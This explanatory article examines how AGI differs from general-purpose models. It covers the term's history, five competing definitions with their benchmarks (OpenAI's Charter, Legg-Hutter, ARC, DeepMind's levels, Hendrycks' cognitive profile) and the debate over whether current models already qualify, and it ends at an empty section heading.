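# What counts as aiming at artificial general intelligence when research targets general-purpose models

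## What is the difference between AGI and a general-purpose model?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad ability across many domains, usually at or above some human level. METR's *AGI*, a 2025 briefing from an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes the common version as a hypothetical system that would match or exceed people at the vast majority of cognitive tasks. A trained model meets the lower standard of being general-purpose if it can do many distinct tasks and companies can build it into many products. General-purpose models already exist, including the one ChatGPT runs on, but researchers disagree about whether AGI does.

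Describing the people who build these models is harder. Suppose two teams train similar models on similar text with similar methods, but one says it is building AGI and the other says it is building a product. Are both doing AGI research, or only the team that uses the word?

Real companies have come close to this. O'Brien (2024), in *Big Tech wants to build artificial general intelligence*, reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had just announced a long-term goal of "building full general intelligence", which would need advances in reasoning, planning and coding. Meta had long employed researchers on those subjects. At Amazon, the head scientist for the voice assistant Alexa became head scientist for AGI. Changing a scientist's title does not change the experiments. Similarly, if Meta's researchers were not doing AGI research the month before the announcement, the announcement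 alone seems a weak reason to say they were doing it the month after.

### Breadth of use and breadth of mind

Part of the confusion comes from the word "general". *Artificial general-purpose intelligence*, a July 2026 newsletter essay by joiningdots, separates two meanings. In economics, the word describes how widely people can apply a technology, whether or not it is intelligent. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg coined the term "general purpose technologies" in 1995 for inventions such as the steam engine and electricity, which spread through many sectors and led to further inventions in those sectors. In cognitive science, "general" refers to a machine's ability to learn, understand and carry knowledge from one domain to another as a person does.

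Electricity shows that a technology can be used very widely without having any cognitive abilities. A machine with very broad cognitive abilities could also, conceivably, be so expensive to run that hardly anyone used it.

The comparison with electricity breaks down in one respect. Electricity needs a toaster to toast bread, but a language model can draft a letter, translate it and write the code for a website itself. If such a model is used nearly everywhere, part of the reason must be its wide ability, which is at least an ingredient of general intelligence. joiningdots reads the European Union's legal definition of a general-purpose model as the economist's kind, but that definition depends on the range of tasks a model can competently perform, which is a property of the model rather than its market. The two senses are therefore distinct but not independent.

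A model can also seem more general than it is because of the software around it. For two years people mocked language models for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". The models work on tokens, which are chunks of text, and predicting tokens is a poor way to count letters. The joiningdots essay describes how developers learned to send counting to a piece of code, arithmetic to a calculator and questions about current events to a search engine. It calls this surrounding software the harness. Anyone who chats with a modern assistant is testing the model and the harness together, and the two combined can be more general than the model alone.

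Generality comes in degrees. Ben Goertzel, the researcher who did the most to spread the term AGI, concedes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general. People aren't totally general either, since they are quick at reading faces and slow at abstract probability. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further, denying in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that general intelligence exists at all, "artificial or natural". On Gopnik's view, nobody will ever build AGI in the strict sense, though a laboratory could still try.

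### The neighbouring terms

Several other terms are similar in meaning to these two. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, collected 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and found that people often use "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably. However, the terms in this table refer to different things.

| Term | What puts a system in the class | Example |
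|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | It works only in one field or on one set of tasks | Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov |
| General-purpose model | It can do many distinct tasks and serve many products | GPT-4, which writes, translates, codes and tutors |
| Foundation model | Its training data are broad enough that developers can adapt it to many tasks | The GPT series; Stable Diffusion, which makes images |
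| Frontier model | It is a general-purpose model at or near the highest current capability | GPT-6 Astra when OpenAI released it in September 2026 |
| Superintelligence | It greatly exceeds human ability in most or all cognitive fields | No agreed real case; HAL 9000 in fiction comes near |

Stanford researchers introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021 for models that learn from broad data and that others then adapt, often by further training. The term refers to how a model is built, so a foundation model need not be general-purpose in the everyday sense. For example, ophthalmologists have foundation models for retinal images that can be reused across many tasks in eye medicine but can't draft a contract. "Frontier model" refers to how a model ranks against others at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 and lost that status only because better models came out.

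Superintelligence differs from both because it concerns level of intelligence as well as breadth. Musser's September 2026 article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models could barely write a paragraph but were general, in the sense that a user could ask them about almost anything. Musser observes that people have recently merged the two dimensions, and many now use "AGI" to mean something far above human ability.

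The meaning of "narrow" has also drifted. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* applies the word to nearly all current AI, because its intelligence shows up only in specialised domains. That description fits Deep Blue but is a poor fit for a model that writes software, summarises case law and translates Portuguese. If "narrow" means "not yet AGI", it no longer distinguishes a chess engine from GPT-4. The puzzle about the two teams depends on that distinction, since nobody would suspect the makers of a chess engine of building AGI.

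### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), in which Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could set off an arms race between great powers. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as "AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Such systems could acquire and reason with general knowledge, and could be used in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or copy the brain, as long as they could replace people in work ranging from running a mine to planning a battle. Gubrud's definition therefore includes both broad intelligence and broad use, whereas the computers of 1997 already had many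 uses without anything like broad intelligence.

Almost nobody noticed the paper. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI. Their provisional title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for Goertzel, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the alternatives less. "Strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using, implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines can have minds. The essay *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), published by Huxiu, a Chinese business and technology site, adds that Gubrud said in an online discussion around 2005 that he had used the term first; Legg recalls that the group replied with roughly "who are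 you?"

The name "artificial general intelligence" suited researchers who were unhappy with the direction AI had taken. The field began in the 1950s with the ambition of building thinking machines. According to *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an online guide that its author still updates, the mainstream turned to specific problems and special-purpose solutions in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the original problem had proved so hard. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, belonged to the small group that wanted to return to the original goal. He told O'Brien, "We don't want to build tools. We want to build a thinking machine." About 40 researchers came to a workshop in 2006, and an annual conference followed from 2008 and a journal from 2009. According to the conference series' description on Underline's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* page, research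 still pursuing the "Grand AI Dream" had come to need a new name.

Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research when the term "AGI" came into use and now teaches ethics and technology at the Hertie School, told Scientific American that the term was "a pejorative". She said it split the field into people doing meaningful work and people supposedly wasting their time on games. She also points out that work on several of those games later helped advance machine intelligence.

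AGI researchers once used the phrase "general-purpose" to describe their own goal. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2012 volume on the theory of AGI, Wang and Goertzel described AGI research as treating intelligence as "a general-purpose capability", open to fundamentally new areas. A company that today says it makes general-purpose AI and has no interest in AGI is using the same term.

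### Broad models from another direction

Many members of this community worked on cognitive architectures, which are blueprints for joining memory, reasoning and perception in one system, or on new kinds of logic. The breakthrough in breadth did not come from the designs they favoured. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the first chapter of the book that Legg named, Pennachin and Goertzel reviewed the available methods and noted that neural networks had produced fewer direct attempts at AGI than the symbolic approach had. But they allowed that AGI might one day arrive through methods "totally unrelated to those described here".

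Deep learning, which trains neural networks of many layers on large amounts of data, began to make rapid progress around 2012. When it is applied to language, the network learns to predict the next word in a passage of text. An algorithm compares each prediction with the word that actually follows and adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error, then repeats this over an enormous amount of writing. The task looks narrow, but a network predicts the next word in a chemistry textbook better if it has learned some chemistry, and the same holds for every subject people write about. For this reason, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president whom Musser interviewed, calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. People who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess, but Agüera y Arcas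 claims that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in these models.

This history doesn't fully support either side of the old dispute. The AGI community was right to want breadth, but it mostly pursued other ways of achieving it. Mainstream researchers achieved breadth by training one very large model on one unusual task, and hardly by combining the chess programs and speech recognisers of the 1990s.

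The ambition to build AGI also moved into companies that used mainstream methods. Legg went on to co-found DeepMind, a London company now part of Google, which in 2010 became one of the first to set out explicitly to develop AGI. OpenAI did the same in 2015. By 2023, these companies' chatbots had become so prominent that, as Wang complains, many people took "AGI" and "large language model" to be the same thing.

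### Three questions that people run together

When somebody asks whether a laboratory is "doing AGI", the question may be about the system, the people or the consequences.

Whether a system is AGI depends on what it can do and on the definition in use, not on what its builder intended. If a company set out to improve its search engine and produced a machine that met the definition, that machine would be AGI.

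Whether a project is aiming at AGI depends on its people and their plans, even if it fails. Pennachin and Goertzel list Japan's Fifth Generation computer project as an attempt at true general intelligence that failed because it lacked a theory of mind. A project's aim can also change. They describe Cyc, an effort since the 1980s to write all of common sense down in formal logic, as an attempt at true AI that drifted away from that goal and later started a side project to return to it. The publisher's description of the volume Goertzel and Pennachin edited distinguishes AGI work from ordinary AI research by its explicit focus on engineering general intelligence. An organization can have this aim without all of its projects clearly sharing it. DeepMind wanted AGI from the start, but Wang leaves its Go-playing program AlphaGo off a list of representative AGI projects because it was not clearly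 oriented to AGI.

The evidence is weakest on whether a project's results bring AGI nearer, which is a question of cause and effect. Pennachin and Goertzel doubted that solving narrow problems one at a time helps as much as most researchers assumed, because the best way to build one ability in isolation often differs from the best way to build it inside an integrated mind. Bryson's example of games suggests the opposite. General-purpose models have a better claim to bringing AGI nearer than either kind of work. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Artificial general intelligence* (2020), researchers agreed that AI systems needed to become more general-purpose whether or not they were "shooting for AGI", and for those who were, a general-purpose AI was "a necessary first step". But a necessary step may still fall well short of AGI, and according to the same passage, the result could be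 only a better multi-tool.

If two teams build models that can do the same things, either both models are AGI or neither is. If the teams also publish the same findings, they advance the field equally, and only their aims can differ. A critic who says that every large laboratory is "building AGI anyway" is usually talking about consequences, while a company that replies that it only makes useful tools is talking about its intentions, so both statements can be true.

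The difference in aim may still matter later. A team that wants AGI has a reason to work on abilities that no customer has requested. It may also hire differently. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told O'Brien that many researchers would choose a well-funded institute whose goal is AGI over an "old-school" one. How outsiders classify the work also affects what they think is happening. Research that the Institute for Law & AI cites found that an analyst's definition of "AI research" directly affects the metrics used to compare countries and laboratories, and so which nation appears to be ahead.

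## How is AGI defined and measured?

Researchers have defined AGI in at least five ways, so two teams that say they want to build it may have different aims. Some definitions concern the work a system can do, while others concern how it learns, how it compares with skilled people, or which mental abilities it has. A model can therefore meet one definition but not another. In September 2026, for example, GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person, but that result doesn't show whether it can do most paid jobs.

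### Economic value

The best-known definition of AGI is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A model that does excellent work only while a person checks each step doesn't meet this definition, because it isn't highly autonomous. A machine that replaced every radiologist and did nothing else wouldn't meet it either, because radiology is a small part of all paid work.

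This definition has the advantage of not requiring a theory of intelligence. If employers can hand most jobs to a system and get better results, the system qualifies, however it works inside. But "most" could refer to the number of jobs, the hours worked or the wages paid. The standard also changes as machines improve. When a machine takes over a task, the task usually becomes cheap and people move to work that machines can't yet do. A system could therefore take over most of the work people did in 2018 without outperforming them at most of the work they are still paid to do.

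*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) objects that economic value is a poor sign of intelligence, because the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. The paper was responding to reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI by $100 billion in profit. The example is much weaker against OpenAI's Charter, because the iPhone does not do most of the work in an economy. A better objection to the Charter is that a machine could match an educated adult in every mental ability and still not qualify, either because it only equals people rather than outperforming them or because so much paid work is physical.

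OpenAI has also defined AGI in other words, so "aiming at AGI" can refer to two different targets even within one company. Its page *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines the term as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a definition that doesn't mention work or autonomy. A system that answered every exam question better than any professor but couldn't finish a week-long job alone might meet this definition but not the Charter's.

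### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, later tried to define intelligence without referring to jobs or people. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this phrase into a formula.

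In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each turn, and the agent earns a reward by guessing how many come up heads. An agent that always guesses one will be right half the time, and no other strategy does better. Anything from chess to running a warehouse can in principle take the same form. An agent's universal intelligence is:

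Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning the rule it uses to choose its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is a single environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
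- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment receives. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's final score.

Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one with a 3-bit description and a more complicated one with a 5-bit description. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. A generalist with an expected reward of 0.8 in the simple environment and 0.2 in the complicated one scores 0.1 + 0.006, or about 0.106. A specialist that earns 0 in the simple environment and 1 in the complicated one scores about 0.031. The generalist's score is more than three times as high, even though the specialist has mastered the task that looks harder.

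Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an IQ test question shows 2, 4, 6, 8, the correct answer is 10. A long polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but no examiner would accept that answer.

Legg and Hutter's formula ranks Deep Blue very low because chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do almost nothing in the others. They show that a crude program that records which actions have led to reward, and mostly repeats those actions, would score higher. At the top of the scale is AIXI, an ideal agent that no real computer could run. Legg and Hutter don't know where humans would rank, because the human brain specialises in information from human senses. The scale therefore has no mark for human level and no point at which a system becomes AGI.

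Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition and a test are different things. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so in practice they run many statistical tests. Researchers could similarly test an agent on a sample of environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) develops a practical version of the measure.

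The weights are harder to defend. The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so the choice of reference computer can change which of two agents ranks higher. Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be minor for highly capable agents if the computer is simple, but they admit that nobody has found an elegant solution. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the rest. An agent that could run a hospital might therefore score barely higher than one that couldn't.

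### Learning efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. He argued that researchers should stop treating skill itself as intelligence. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, a developer can make a system good at almost any single task, so success at that task is weak evidence of how the system would handle a new one. Suppose two people who have never touched a piano pass the same exam, one after 100 hours of practice and the other after 1,000. They have equal skill, but the first learned ten times as efficiently.

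*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) explains that intelligence, as Chollet defines it, depends on the range of tasks, how much they differ from what the system has already seen, the knowledge it started with and the experience it needed. By this definition, if two systems have the same starting knowledge and experience, the more intelligent one is skilled at a wider and less familiar range of tasks.

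Chollet also published a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. In its puzzles, the system sees a few examples of coloured squares on a grid, works out the pattern and produces a new grid that completes it, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. Accuracy on these puzzles is only part of what Chollet wanted to measure. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

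The test's third version, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), makes efficiency part of the score. The system enters an unfamiliar game without instructions, has to discover the goal, and gets credit according to how many actions it needs compared with people. The Decoder reported that the score uses the square of this efficiency to penalise brute force. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline would earn a quarter of the credit rather than half.

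*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the tests, reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Four months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9% when OpenAI's own software preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. With that software, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines.

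Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the higher score to the software. This is only partly right, because the same model produced both scores and much of what the software preserved was the model's own reasoning. The lower score is still better for comparing models from different companies, because they all use the same standard set-up.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", and says Astra's score is not proof of AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test like this may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. ARC Prize responds by treating each test as a measure of the gap that remains and writing a new one when systems master the old.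 This is reasonable, but it makes a low score better evidence against AGI than a high score is for it. The result also does not settle whether Astra meets the Charter's standard. EconoTimes pointed out in October 2026 that OpenAI had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of professional work.

### Levels of AGI

The 2023 *Levels of AGI* framework, by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates a system on performance and generality instead of drawing a single dividing line, much as engineers grade the automation of cars. As quoted in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), the framework defines performance as how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold".

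Performance has five levels above level 0, which means no AI. An Emerging system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system the 90th and a Virtuoso system the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. Systems are also classed as either narrow or general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a version of the framework in which AlphaGo is a Virtuoso narrow system and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is a Superhuman narrow one. The leading chatbots of about 2024 were general but only Emerging.

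The framework makes it easy to say that a chatbot is broader than AlphaFold but much worse at AlphaFold's best task. However, it treats breadth crudely, as a choice between narrow and general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, 2025) adapts the framework and proposes five grades of generality instead. This would help with a model that handles text and code well but can't interpret a photograph, since "narrow" and "general" both describe it badly. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out the two schemes together.

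*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the separate problem that a definition by performance can be so loose that existing systems meet it trivially. Morris and colleagues can reply that nobody should use "AGI" without naming the level, because "Emerging AGI" and "Expert AGI" are very different achievements. This reply works only if people keep naming the level. Anyone who leaves it out can announce that AGI arrived with the first good chatbots, and the team behind such a chatbot would then count as having already built AGI rather than as aiming at it.

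The framework also has no fixed list of tasks. Morris and colleagues wanted tasks that matter in the real world, but a tester has to choose which ones to include before testing whether a system does "most" of them at the 50th percentile.

### The human cognitive profile

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as any AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". They divide that adult's abilities according to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which draws on a century of work by psychologists on which tasks to include in tests of human ability. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many different mental tests and looking for groups of scores that rise and fall together. Each group points to a broad ability, such as working memory, which contains several narrower ones. Almost all major IQ tests now follow the theory.

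Hendrycks and colleagues use ten domains and give each a maximum of 10 points, so that an AI with full marks everywhere scores 100%.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history and culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Recognising letters, understanding documents, writing clearly | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus | 4 | 10 |
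| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving problems that learned routines don't cover | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding information in mind and changing it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting, reasoning about and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
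| Auditory processing | Understanding and producing speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each domain's score is the sum of scores for narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, offers up to 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for understanding what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to an unstated rule. GPT-5 earned 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 7. Its total across all ten domains is 9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57.

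Testers grade a system by hand, using example questions and the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this method partly because companies sometimes train their models on material that closely resembles a published test. But two careful testers using this method may reach different totals.

GPT-5 also scores zero for long-term memory storage, which the total doesn't show. Typical tasks in this domain require the system to recall what topic it discussed with someone yesterday, or how the draft of a novel it read the day before ended. A person who failed all of them would need constant care, but failing them lowers an AI's score by only 10 points. A system with 9 points in every domain would score 90%, and so would one with 10 points in nine domains and none for memory storage. The first resembles a capable adult, while the second can't remember anything it learned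 last week. Hendrycks and colleagues give nearly the same example, call the condition "amnesia" and recommend reporting the whole profile with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues against using an ordinary average because it lets a strong domain make up for a missing one. Fourati's method raises each domain's percentage to a power p, averages the results and then reverses the power. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores reduce the result more. When p is 0, the result is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. Averaging the results over all values of p from −1 to 1 lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's from 58% (one point above the total in the table) to 24%.

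If a system scores exactly zero in one domain, Fourati's measure gives zero for every p at or below 0, however good the other nine scores are. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to keep the calculation from breaking down, and GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% depends on that choice. Fourati also observes that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores of roughly 10% and 18% on the second version of ARC, but percentages on unrelated scales can be close by chance. The underlying point still holds despite both problems, because raising GPT-5's memory storage from 0 to 3 points would add only 3 points to the ordinary total, although it might change what the system can do more than any other improvement of that size.

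Whether current systems lack memory depends partly on what the tester counts as the system. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that developers compensate for missing memory by giving a model very long documents to read, and for unreliable recall by attaching a search engine. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing the whole system with its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose the components, which may not be separable anyway. They admit that this resembles saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Burnell and colleagues would credit an assistant with memory if it saved notes and reread them the next day, but Hendrycks and colleagues might not.

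Nobody appears to have published a Hendrycks score for a 2026 model. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so GPT-5's 57% is a poor guide to the best current systems. Astra's success with ARC's games is mainly relevant to on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 already had 7 points out of 10, so even a perfect result would add only 3. Memory storage, where GPT-5 scored 0, could add 10. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an October 2025 essay in AI Frontiers, one of the definition's co-authors gave a 50% chance that some AI would score at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

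Burnell and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind and include Legg and Morris, think earlier efforts cover too little of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. They propose their own list of ten faculties, which adds attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). They would give the same private tasks to AI systems and a large sample of people, then report where each system ranks among those people on each faculty, without combining the ranks into a single score. This is the most careful plan for measurement in the group, but much of it doesn't exist yet, and they find large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

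A profile based on human abilities may also be unsuitable for machines. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll groups reflect how abilities vary together in people, and an AI might reach the same results by other means. Burnell and colleagues accept that some parts of human cognition may not matter in machines, but they say a system with a serious weakness in any of their ten faculties will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do. Researchers can test that claim, but Burnell and colleagues offer it only as a hypothesis.

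### Human level and physical tasks

Most of these definitions refer to human ability, but they differ in which humans they mean. OpenAI's Charter refers only to "humans". Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, whereas Burnell and colleagues would use a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. The choice of comparison group makes a large difference for specialised tasks. Most adults can't read chest X-rays at all, so a system that reads them badly could beat the median adult while being far worse than any radiologist.

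ARC Prize learned how much the choice of human baseline matters when it tested its games on about 500 members of the public. It originally compared AI systems with the second-best human player. According to *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, an early choice on at least one level could prevent a player from reaching the lowest number of actions, however well they played afterwards. With such a strong baseline, one unlucky guess could dominate the score. ARC Prize now uses the median number of actions among people who completed the level. This is still stricter than the median of everyone who tried, because it excludes people who gave up.

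The required level of performance varies as much as the comparison group. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) separates weak AGI, which performs tasks at the level of an average person, from full AGI, which performs roughly all intellectual tasks at or above expert level without help. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* lists another definition that requires an AI to beat "the smartest humans" at every cognitive skill. Even the "well-educated adult" standard from Hendrycks and colleagues is more demanding than it sounds. Many college graduates would lose points on calculus alone, and Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents mastery of all ten domains, which is well beyond what a degree certifies.

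The definitions also differ on whether physical tasks count. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. Morris and colleagues say physical ability makes a system more general, but they don't require it. Burnell and colleagues include body movements among the outputs a system might generate. The Charter doesn't mention physical tasks, but nursing, plumbing and cooking are economically valuable work, and a system that can act only through a computer could do only parts of them.

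A definition of AGI that excludes physical work is easier to meet, but one that includes it can distract from what AI can already do. Seven months before Hendrycks published a definition of AGI, he argued with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the term was not very useful. They wrote that an AI could threaten national security and still not count as AGI because it can't fold clothes or drive a car. They also thought abilities would arrive at such different times that there would be no clear point at which AI became AGI. The later definition sets that point at 100%, but its uneven profiles support their argument that abilities arrive at different times.

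### What each definition implies for a project

All five definitions describe a finished system. When applied to a project, they imply different goals. For example, a team trying to give a chatbot lasting memory is working on the largest gap under one definition, but another definition doesn't specifically require lasting memory.

| Definition | A research goal that would count as aiming at AGI | A research goal that would not |
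|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Systems that do most paid work better than people and without supervision | An assistant that helps in many jobs while people stay in charge |
| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | A learner that succeeds in as many environments as possible, although no score marks the point of arrival | A program that masters one complicated game |
| Chollet's learning efficiency, in ARC Prize's version | A system that picks up any human skill with as little practice as a person needs | A model that gains each new skill only through vast amounts of extra training data |
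| Morris and colleagues' levels | A general system at a named level, such as the median skilled adult on most tasks | A protein predictor, even one that outperforms every scientist |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' cognitive profile | A system with full marks in all ten domains, including memory storage | A model that improves only at mathematics, or a robot with skilful hands |

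## Are general-purpose models already AGI, or a route to it?

Some researchers and executives believe that general-purpose models are already AGI. If so, a company that improves them is refining AGI rather than trying to reach it. Others believe that AGI doesn't exist yet but that better models of the same kind will become AGI, and still others believe that AGI needs a different method.

### The case that AGI is already here

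Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president who calls language "AGI-complete", and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that language models were already AGI in a 2023 essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. As Musser summarises it, their evidence was that these models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. A chess engine only plays chess, but a user could ask a 2023 language model to turn a recipe into a limerick, or show it two examples of an invented code and ask for a third, and it would usually make a fair attempt.

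Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared these models with ENIAC, an American electronic computer completed in 1945. ENIAC was slow and often broke down, but it was already a general-purpose computer because its operators could set it up for many different calculations. On this view, GPT-4's invented facts and clumsy arithmetic show a low level of ability but don't count against its generality. Agüera y Arcas still held this view in 2026, when he told Musser, "We got AGI when we started to have language."

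"Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" argues that today's frontier models already qualify as AGI. This is correct if "AGI" means only breadth, and Morris and colleagues would call such a system Emerging AGI. The essay says other people are reluctant to agree because they distrust the available tests, are loyal to rival theories of AI, believe humans are special or worry about the economy. A simpler explanation is that most people expect the term to imply competence as well. GPT-4, the best model of 2023, scored 27% on the cognitive profile that Hendrycks and colleagues later drew up.

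Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California, San Diego, made a bolder claim in *Nature* in February 2026. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, they argue that current models are broad and have also reached the human level. They reject any requirement that people themselves don't meet. A surgeon who can't read music and sometimes misremembers a name is still generally intelligent, so an AI doesn't need to be perfect or master every field. It also doesn't need a humanlike mind or the ability to outdo the best experts. They accept roughly the evidence that would convince us a stranger is intelligent, such as sensible conversation, passed exams and good work in several subjects, and they argue that the models provide plenty of it. The models also pass Alan Turing's test of whether a judge can tell a machine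 from a person in conversation. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges who chatted with a person and with GPT-4.5 took the model for the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a persona.

The principle is sound because a test of general intelligence that most people fail is a bad test. It also weakens a popular reply. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales confidently predicted that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" at which GPT-6 Astra fails. He is probably right, but adults also fail at odd things, and optical illusions fool nearly everyone. Astra's failures at such tasks would refute only the claim that it matches every human ability.

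The comparison with people is weaker for learning. The surgeon could take music lessons and still be able to read music a year later. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, so it could know as little about music as the surgeon but be much less able to learn it. Chen and colleagues judge a model by what it can do now, while a person's intelligence also includes what they could learn to do.

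### OpenAI's "AGI era"

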